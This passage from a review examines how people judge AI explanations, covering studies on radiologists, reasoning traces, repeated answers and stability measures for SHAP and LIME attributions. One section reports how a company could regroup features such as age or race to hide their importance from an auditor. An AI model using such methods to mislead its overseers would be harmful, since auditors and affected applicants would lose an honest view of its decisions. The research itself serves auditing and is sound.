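The benefit of two-sided explanations may depend on whether the reader knows enough to weigh the arguments. When participants said they might solve a problem given more time, they judged correctly most often with two-sided explanations (64.0%, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone). When they said they could not solve it, they did slightly better with the full trace (58.9%) than with two-sided explanations (56.7%).

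### Radiologists with a diagnosis, a list or step-by-step reasoning

Experts can check more of a rationale than students can. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan, and asked them to type their diagnoses. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

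The ranges in the table cover both cases with a correct explanation and cases with an incorrect one. The figures for the ranked list refer to the first diagnosis.

| | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points, not significant | 2.5 points, not significant | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
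| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. They followed right diagnoses slightly more often, and they had more right diagnoses to follow, because asking GPT-4 for reasoning changed its answers. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often as the other group did, although Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped them spot and correct the AI's errors.

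The researchers tried to separate these effects in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. Among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The second comparison separates the effects better but leaves out many cases, including those where the format could have mattered most. The benefit of reasoning over a bare diagnosis is therefore plausible but not settled.

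With the ranked list, radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis at least twice as often as they followed a wrong diagnosis in either of the other formats. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but below a wrong one. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the reasoning averaged 189.

Spitzer and colleagues think that five named options may look like a complete set and discourage people from considering others. Radiologists may also have relied on the ranking and chosen the first item. Showing the same five diagnoses in a different order would help distinguish these explanations. If radiologists' choices followed the order, a second run of the model that only swapped the first two items could change a patient's diagnosis.

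### Links between reasoning steps

Readers of step-by-step reasoning may want to know how the steps depend on each other, as well as whether each is true. How the steps are presented can affect how well people check them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six formats, including a bare answer, a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem split into smaller problems. All the formats led to the same correct answers, but the researchers planted one error in some of the texts.

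People preferred the formats that included a plan or broke the problem into smaller ones, but they detected and located errors better in the plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often marked correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check. The comparison mainly covers arithmetic and logic, because the researchers planted errors in factual questions for only two formats.

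Finding an error in a step doesn't require knowing what the step did to the model's output. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested that directly. They took reasoning traces from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, for 15 school mathematics problems and split each trace into sentences. They then deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others and had the model write the next sentence again. In their definition, an earlier step c influences a later step t if

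next sentence after steps 1 to t−1 ≠ next sentence after the same steps without c

where "≠" means a difference in meaning, not just in wording. A language model rated the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only clear cases, with ratings of 2 or less for a real change and 8 or more for none. They turned off random sampling, so that only the deletion could change the result. They also never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would then simply write that sentence again.

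Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions based on these deletions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

One trace concerned a man named James who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options included a sentence that restated the numbers in the problem and one that read "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the "Hmm" sentence affected the target sentence, but deleting the restated numbers did not, even though they look like its obvious source.

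| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Individual participants, on average | 29.0% |
| Best participant | 48% |
| Questions about DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% |
| Questions about Qwen3 | 20.9% |
| Most popular answer, where at least half agreed | 40% |

Participants did only slightly better than chance, and those with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better than the rest. Spending longer on a question didn't help either. Performance differed much more between the two models than between any groups of participants, and participants averaged below chance on Qwen3. Intuition about such links may therefore work somewhat better for one model than for another.

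Collective answers were better but still poor. At least half of the participants chose the same option on 25 of the 50 questions, and that option was right on 10 of them (40%, though the paper's abstract gives 42%). If each popular answer had a one-in-four chance of being right, 10 or more would be right about 7% of the time, so even the improvement over guessing is uncertain. A committee's agreement on why a model reached its conclusion is therefore little reason for confidence in that explanation.

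### Reading a trace as a causal account

Levy and colleagues' result is consistent with people having understood the arithmetic. In the sprint example, the original problem also gave the figure of 60 metres, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. Similarly, if two documents in a loan file listed the applicant's income, removing one might change nothing, even though the decision depended on income. A participant who chose the restated numbers had correctly seen where the information appeared, but not which deletion would change the next sentence.

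The test also concerned the next sentence rather than the final answer, and deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" may change what the model writes next without affecting that answer. The experiment measures understanding rather than reliance, because participants did not have to accept or reject anything.

Even with these limits, the evidence is a reason not to assume that a trace shows what influenced the model. An overseer can still check the trace as an argument, by asking whether each claim is true and whether the conclusion follows. If the trace lists the applicant's income as £3,000 a month and debt as £500, the loan officer can compare both figures with the file. This can reveal a bad recommendation whether or not those sentences influenced the model.

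The experiment gives officers little reason to treat the text as a causal account. If the seventh sentence of a trace mentions the applicant's age, for example, an officer can't reliably conclude that the model would have decided differently without that sentence, or that such a brief remark could not have mattered. A better check is to delete the sentence and run the model again, or to change the age in the application and compare the recommendations. Changing the age tests more directly whether age affected the recommendation, because the model could use age without mentioning it. Someone who approves a system can run such tests on hundreds of applications, but an officer with one case on the screen usually can't.

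Many readers take the text as a causal account. Nine of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study thought that ChatGPT's responses showed, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from the step-by-step form and others from the sources. People's sense of having understood the process is also unreliable. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after the answer already existed. Participants still found these explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces.

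### When the same question gets several answers

A language model can give a different rationale each time someone asks the same question, but most interfaces show only one, so overseers rarely see this variation. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 university students one answer from GPT-4 and, in other rounds, ten answers to the same question. One of the ten-answer rounds highlighted similar passages in colour. Each student worked on one of four questions, which stayed the same in every round.

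The number of answers had no significant overall effect on questionnaire scores for trust, workload and how human the AI seemed. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed an effect. The interviews are more useful because they show how people interpreted the variation.

Five students asked a language model whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and why. The ten answers differed in structure and in which reasons they emphasized, but agreed on the main point. Some of the students took that agreement as a sign of reliability, and the changes in rationale seemed harmless to them. One said that if the main answer stayed the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought the model must be drawing on a reliable source.

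A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. Another group had a logic puzzle about three women, in which Keira is the oldest child in her family and the question is who has an elder brother. Of the ten answers the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira, who cannot have one. Several of these then contradict themselves, and one ends by naming Clarissa, the right answer. A reader could see the mistake by following the reasoning, but would choose wrongly by trusting the most common opening.

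Disagreement among the model's answers made some students more careful. One who worked on the puzzle said that a single answer would have been easier to trust, but that seeing so many different ones suggested the model had "no idea what it's talking about". But another student thought the varied answers about who invented the light bulb showed how much the model knew, and a third found variation in the advice about work-life balance natural, because a person asked ten times would also phrase things differently.

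## Stability criteria for each part of an explanation

Students who saw ten answers from a language model had to decide for themselves whether the differences mattered. Feature attributions consist of numbers, so researchers can calculate how far apart two of them are, but choosing a formula is difficult. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found more than 23 formulas for robustness alone. Each formula suits some uses of an explanation but not others.

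Suppose the loan officer reopens the same application a week later. The model and its prediction of 0.75 are unchanged, but the scores are different.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| Debt | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Employment | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Age | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Postcode | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Income and debt still rank first and second, and no sign has changed. But age has replaced employment in third place, and income's score has fallen by 40%.

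SHAP scores add up exactly, so random error alone doesn't explain the second version. Its scores total +0.16, so the average prediction must now be 0.59 instead of 0.50. This could happen if the bank started comparing applicants with its existing customers instead of with all applicants. Both versions can be correct because, as Sarpong and Commey argue, an attribution has meaning only relative to choices like this one.

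### Which features are in the top set

For an overseer who reads only the names of the top features, the relevant measure is top-k agreement. Krishna and colleagues based it on their interviews with data scientists:

top-k agreement = number of features in both top-k sets / k

Top-3 agreement between the two loan explanations is 2/3, which is hardly better than chance. Two random selections of three of the five features would share 60% of their features on average. The result also depends on k. The top-2 sets are identical, and so are the top-4 sets, so a bank should measure agreement for the number of features its screen shows. If the screen shows three, the officer sees age appear, and people can react strongly to a sensitive feature.

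In 2022, Krishna and colleagues used this measure to compare different explanation methods on the same prediction. Agreement was relatively high for a model that rated criminal defendants, but they compared the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. With photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of the top regions. With news articles, they compared the top 11 words, and two closely related methods shared 61% of them, which was among the better results. The list an officer sees can therefore depend heavily on which method the bank chose.

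### The order of the features

Rank agreement is stricter because it counts only features that hold the same position in both top-k sets. For the loan, it is also 2/3 when k is three. Krishna and colleagues found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods on news articles.

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If d is the difference between a feature's two positions and n is the number of features, then

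Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Employment and age each move by one place, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With five features and no ties, this is the highest possible value short of a perfect match, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Swapping income and debt would also give 0.9, although an officer who reads from the top would be more likely to notice. For someone who cares only about certain pairs, such as whether income outranks debt, it is better to count how many pairs keep their order, which here is nine of the ten.

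None of these figures shows in advance which positions an officer can trust. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) address this in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* by running an explanation method many times on the same case, which gives each feature a spread of scores instead of a single one. They then measure how far apart two features' spreads are, from 0 when they coincide to 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair is at least a chosen distance apart.

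Suppose the scores in the first version vary independently between runs, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. The spreads for employment and age are then 0.55 apart by this measure, and age would outrank employment in about 24% of runs. The other pairs are almost completely separate. If the required distance is 0.9, the explanation is 3-stable because income, debt and employment are all far enough apart.

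However, a 3-stable explanation doesn't guarantee a stable top-3 set. The definition compares the top three features with each other but not with the fourth, so age could still replace employment in a quarter of runs. A designer who wants a stable top-3 set also has to check the gap between the third and fourth features.

Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. In explanations of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, SHAP had at least as many reliable positions as LIME for every case in two datasets, and for 96% and 74% of cases in the other two. SHAP's scores were nearly identical across runs in the first two datasets because the researchers gave it many samples. A bank that used fewer samples might get a less stable ranking.

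### Longer lists when features are nearly tied

A designer can also let the length of the list vary. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "inflated top-k" set, which contains the usual top k items plus any that nearly made it. A setting called ε determines how close those items must be. When only two items compete for the last place, the lower one joins the list if it trails by less than ε/√2.

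With ε at 0.02, the cut-off is a gap of about 0.014. Employment and age are 0.01 apart in both versions of the loan explanation, so the officer would see income, debt, employment and age in each. Any reaction to age would no longer depend on a difference of 0.01.

Liang and colleagues prove that if two sets of scores differ by less than ε overall, their inflated lists share at least k items. They also prove that, under some natural conditions, no other rule with this guarantee can return exactly k items more often. The two loan explanations differ by much more than 0.02, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Their lists match only because the same two features happen to be nearly tied in both.

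The researchers tested the method on film ratings. They repeatedly drew 1,000 viewers at random, listed the 20 films with the highest average scores, and checked how removing one viewer changed the list. The ordinary top 20 changed for 12% of removals on average, and for 85% in the worst sample. With the inflated lists, the versions before and after a removal had fewer than 20 films in common for 0.9% of removals on average, and for 3.8% in the worst sample. The inflated lists contained only 21.2 films on average.

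A similar method for complete rankings returns a set of possible rankings instead of a single one. In a simulation with five features, removing one data point changed the ordinary ranking 18% of the time. The sets from before and after the removal had no ranking in common only 1.6% of the time, and they contained 1.8 rankings on average. Liang and colleagues did not test either method on LIME or SHAP scores, or on people. An officer who sees four features one day and three the next might think the difference is meaningful.

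### The direction of each feature

An overseer who checks whether debt counts against an applicant needs the features' signs to stay the same. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) used a measure called signed-set agreement, which is 1 if two explanations have the same top-k features with the same signs, in any order, and 0 otherwise. With k set to three, the two loan explanations score 0 because age has replaced employment in the top three.

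That score would mislead someone interested only in the direction of each feature's effect, since no sign has changed. Meyer and colleagues therefore also used a measure that ignores changes in which features are in the top-k set. It is 1 if every feature in either top-k set has the same sign in both explanations, as is the case for the loan explanations.

The researchers were concerned about applicants who act on an explanation. A bank might tell someone that their income was too low and then retrain its model, after which their credit score becomes the main obstacle. To study this, the researchers trained a neural network on loan records with 23 features, then retrained it from scratch after adding a little random noise to the data. The table compares the explanations before and after retraining by their top three features.

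| | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of top features that stayed, with the same sign | 63% | 64% |
| Cases in which all the signs stayed the same | 45% | 91% |
| Cases with the same three features and the same signs | 18% | 19% |

The set of features changed with both KernelSHAP and LIME, and the two methods look equally unstable by signed-set agreement. But the signs nearly always held with KernelSHAP, while they often changed with LIME. An officer who checks only the direction of the main factors would therefore be much safer with KernelSHAP. Neither method would be safe for an officer who relies on the list of feature names.

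Explanations were more stable on an income dataset with only six features, where signed-set agreement was 86% for LIME and 65% for KernelSHAP. On the loan data, signed-set agreement reached 90% for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's sensitivity to each feature over many slightly altered copies of the case.

Meyer and colleagues changed the model as well as the explanation, so some of the differences may be correct. If the retrained network uses different features, a faithful list of features has to change.

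### The size of the scores

An officer who adds up scores depends on their magnitudes. One common criterion is maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the list of scores that a small change in the input can cause:

maximum sensitivity = largest value of ‖w(x′) − w(x)‖ for any x′ within distance r of x

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is a slightly altered copy and w is the list of scores. The double bars mean the straight-line distance between two lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each score. Nofshin and colleagues use a similar measure that also divides by the distance between x and x′, so the same change in the scores counts for more when the input changed less.

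The same distance can compare the two loan explanations, although there it was the bank's comparison group that changed:

√(0.12² + 0.07² + 0.03² + 0.01² + 0²) ≈ 0.14

A limit on this distance also limits how much the other parts of the explanation can change. If the distance can't exceed 0.02, no score can move by more than 0.02, and the total can't move by more than about 0.045. Two features can swap places only if their scores are within about 0.028 of each other, so employment and age could still swap, but income and debt could not. A sign can flip only if the score is within 0.02 of zero. Keeping the ranking and signs fixed doesn't limit the distance in the same way, because every score could halve without changing either.

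Many studies compare shares of the total instead of raw scores. If we add up the sizes of all the scores, income accounts for 41% of the first explanation and 36% of the second. Its raw score fell by 40%, but its share fell much less because the other scores shrank too. Shares are a reasonable choice if the screen stretches the longest bar to a fixed length, but they hide the change from an officer who reads the numbers.

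Developers can train a model in ways that make magnitudes steadier. Meyer and colleagues derived a limit on how much a model's sensitivity to each feature can change after training on slightly different data. The limit is lower when the two datasets are more similar, when the model responds smoothly to its inputs, and when training penalizes large weights more heavily. In an experiment with life-expectancy data, the average change was 0.295 without the penalty, 0.150 with a small one and 0.003 with a larger one. Part of that drop may have occurred because smaller weights shrink the sensitivities themselves.

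### An experiment in which magnitudes moved and rankings barely did

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how a routine choice in preparing data affects SHAP and LIME. A random forest predicted from 12 features whether people earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed but grouped people's ages in six different ways before the model received them. In the coarsest grouping, which had three groups of equal width, everyone younger than about 41 counted as 29.2 years old. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people under each grouping.

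Both methods use random samples, so Patel reran each one on the original data to measure its noise, then compared that noise with the effect of grouping.

| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Groupings that moved age's score by more than the noise | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Typical movement, as a multiple of the noise | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
| Lowest median Spearman correlation after grouping | 0.979 | 0.986 |
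| Median top-3 agreement after grouping | 100% | 100% |
| Median Spearman correlation between two runs on the original data | 0.997 | 0.944 |

Running LIME again changed its rankings more than grouping did. Without the noise control, LIME would have seemed to respond to every grouping. Grouping may still have had a real effect, smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs, because Patel used the same random samples before and after grouping but different ones to measure the noise.

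The factor of 59 is so large partly because SHAP's noise was only 0.0004. The largest typical movement in age's score was 0.02, or two percentage points of probability, and the other five groupings moved it by less than one point. An officer who adds up scores would hardly notice such a change, but would easily notice income's fall of 0.12 in the second loan explanation.

Although the overall rankings were stable, age itself changed rank under the coarsest grouping for 80% of people with SHAP and 62% with LIME. The correlation stayed high because it covers 12 features and most of the others kept their ranks. An overseer can't rely on that correlation to tell whether age matters more than occupation.

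The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, so checking the model's outputs would not have revealed any of this. Depending on the grouping, 45% to 94% kept the same predicted class but had a change in age's SHAP score larger than 95% of the noise.

The experiment covered one dataset, one feature and one type of model. Grouping also changes the model's input. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, explaining the model with grouped ages is the same as explaining the original model with rounded ages, both for the person being explained and for the people they are compared with. Part of the change in the explanation is therefore a correct response to a different input. Nobody tested whether the changes would affect a reader's decision.

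### When regrouping age lowered its rank

In an earlier study, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found much larger changes in rank. For one person, age was the most important feature in an income prediction, but it fell to fifth when they sorted ages into 12 groups without changing the model. In other tests, they retrained the model on the grouped data, and age moved by as many as 20 places. When age had been the top feature, it often fell three to five places.

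The two studies counted features differently. The income data that Hwang and colleagues used had only eight features, so a feature could move 20 places only if each category, such as each occupation, was ranked separately. Patel kept occupation as a single feature because separate categories would distort the ranks. Hwang and colleagues also reported the most extreme changes and individual examples, while Patel reported medians. So both results can be right, since a typical explanation may keep its ranking while some people's explanations change a great deal.

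The extreme cases matter because someone could produce them deliberately. Hwang and colleagues imagine a company that wants an auditor to believe its model hardly uses age. Without retraining the model, they used a search program to choose the age groups that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible. The scores still added up to the model's original output for at least 88% of people. In a dataset about public health insurance, combining Black and white people into one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero. An auditor who reran SHAP on the company's prepared data would keep getting much the same misleading ranking.

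### The position of highlighting

For a saliency map, the highlighting should move when the evidence moves. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, give the example of a heart trace. If a model detects an abnormal heartbeat wherever it occurs, shifting the trace by a second should leave the prediction alone and shift the highlighting by a second. This property is called equivariance, and they score it as follows:

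equivariance = average similarity between the map of the shifted trace and the shifted map of the original trace

The average covers all the shifts considered, and a score of 1 is perfect. The measure makes sense only if the shift doesn't change the model's output. It would suit the loan officer's balance curve if the model treated a large transfer the same way in March as in April, but it doesn't apply to a table of features.

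Some maps fail this test. In one of Crabbé and van der Schaar's examples, transforming a picture visibly changed the saliency map, even though the network's probability that the picture showed a T-shirt stayed exactly the same.

A map can also pass while marking the wrong place. If highlighting always fell nine points to the right of the true feature, it would move perfectly with the signal and score 1. In the 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues, shifts of about that size left people barely better than chance at forward simulation. The score also ignores overall brightness, because its similarity measure compares only the relative strengths of the highlighting, so a map that faded to half its strength everywhere would still score 1.

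Comparing maps pixel by pixel can wrongly count differences that nobody would see. Krishna and colleagues measured a rank correlation of only 0.001 between the pixels of two methods' maps. Two maps could mark the same lung and still rank its thousands of pixels in unrelated orders. For a radiologist who looks at regions, comparing the overlap between the highlighted areas would be more useful.

### Soft stability

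Another kind of stability concerns the model's prediction instead of the display. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, begin with the features an explanation selects and hide everything else from the model. They then reveal a few of the hidden features at random and check whether the prediction stays the same:

stability rate = Pr(same prediction after revealing up to r hidden features)

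They call this soft stability. Hard stability, an older and stricter version, requires the prediction to stay the same under every possible addition. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph that were enough for a model to classify it as a loggerhead sea turtle. Revealing three more pieces changed the prediction to "coral reef". Someone who took the selected parts as the reason for the first prediction would have missed how easily the rest of the picture could change it.

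Testing every combination is usually impossible, so the researchers test a random sample. About 150 trials are enough to estimate the stability rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, however many features there are. For 2,000 photographs, they selected the top quarter of each picture's 196 patches. LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than methods based on the model's sensitivity to each pixel, and all of these methods did better than random selection. The methods were harder to tell apart on short texts.

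The two loan explanations show why this differs from a stable display. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's output with some features hidden is the average plus the scores of the visible features, and that any output above 0.5 counts as "repay".

| Visible features | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Top three only | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Top three and the fourth | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top three and postcode | 0.66 | 0.68 |
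| All five | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The prediction is always "repay", so both lists have a stability rate of 100%, but the officer sees employment as the third feature in one list and age in the other. Conversely, a method with no random element would highlight the same parts of the turtle photograph on every run, even though three more patches would change the answer.

Soft stability is closer to faithfulness, because it tests whether the listed features are enough to support the prediction. It helps an overseer who wants to know whether those features were all that mattered, but not one who compares today's list with last week's.

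### Whether the right criterion depends on the task

If people use explanations differently in different tasks, the property of an explanation that helps them should also depend on the task. Nofshin and colleagues tested this with three tasks. The first was forward simulation. In the second, called "forbidden features", people decided whether the AI had used a feature it shouldn't have, as a compliance officer would. In the third, they judged how the output would change if one feature changed, as a rejected applicant might.

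The researchers constructed explanations that were as faithful, as stable across similar cases, or as short as possible, rather than using LIME or SHAP. They tested the explanations first on simulated users, which were simple decision trees, and then on people. Faithfulness mattered for forward simulation and for forbidden features, and stability mattered for judging the effect of a change.

A stable explanation can fail a compliance check. In one of their examples, the AI used its first feature in one case but not in another. The faithful explanation gave that feature a score of −1.00 in the first case and 0 in the second. The stable one gave it −0.85 in both, so a compliance officer would wrongly conclude that the AI had used the feature in the second case.

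Stability helped with the third task for a related reason. Some of the AI functions rose or fell overall but had many small ups and downs. The most faithful explanation described the slope at the applicant's exact values, which might lie in a small dip. The stable explanation described the overall trend, which is a better guide to what happens after a larger change, such as adding ten points to a credit score.

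Nofshin and colleagues chose functions that forced a trade-off between these properties, and they recommend using test questions on which the simulated users had done well only with the best type of explanation. Their study shows that the task can determine which property people need, but not how often this happens with real models. The benefit of faithfulness for forward simulation is consistent with the later results of Baer and colleagues. Neither study compared stable sets with stable rankings or signs, so the support for matching a separate criterion to each part is still mostly reasoning about how people use that part.

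### Explanations that are stable and false

As Patel acknowledges, an explanation that never changed would score perfectly on stability tests. If a bank printed the first loan explanation for every applicant, its top-k agreement, rank agreement, Spearman correlation and signed-set agreement would all be 1, and its maximum sensitivity would be 0. Repeated runs would never differ, so all five positions in the ranking would be reliable by Conti and colleagues' definition.

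Equivariance rules out some empty explanations but not others. A map that always highlights the middle of a signal fails because the highlighting doesn't move when the signal does, but a map that highlights the whole signal evenly passes. Soft stability is also easy to satisfy if a model approves nearly everyone, since almost any list of features would leave the prediction unchanged.

People usually reply that an explanation must be faithful as well as stable. Nofshin and colleagues test faithfulness by using the scores to recreate the model's outputs for similar cases and measuring the error. The printed explanation would do badly on this test because it can't account for an applicant whose debt matters more than usual.

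Simpler checks can miss a false explanation. Adding up the scores would catch this bank, because they total 0.75 for every applicant, but not a bank that moved age's 0.09 onto income. LIME reports how well its formula fits the model's outputs, but in Patel's experiment the median fit stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even when age's score had clearly changed.

Second, the explanation should change when the model really changes. The bank could train a version of its model that doesn't use debt and check that debt's score falls to zero. Researchers also use "sanity checks", in which they scramble what a model has learned and see whether its explanations change. Sarpong and Commey list failures of these checks among the common problems with feature attributions.

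These requirements also help interpret results like those of Meyer and colleagues, where only 19% of KernelSHAP's explanations kept the same top three features and signs after retraining. If repeated runs on the unchanged model usually give the same three features, random sampling can't be the main cause. The bank could then change an applicant's debt or income in both models and compare how the outputs change. If the outputs change differently, the difference between the old and new explanations may accurately reflect a difference between the models.

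It isn't always clear what should count as a real change. When Patel grouped applicants' ages, the applicants stayed the same, but the numbers given to the model changed, and so did the SHAP explanations. Patel points out that this sensitivity is a strength if the explanation is about what the model received, and a weakness if it is about the person's actual age.
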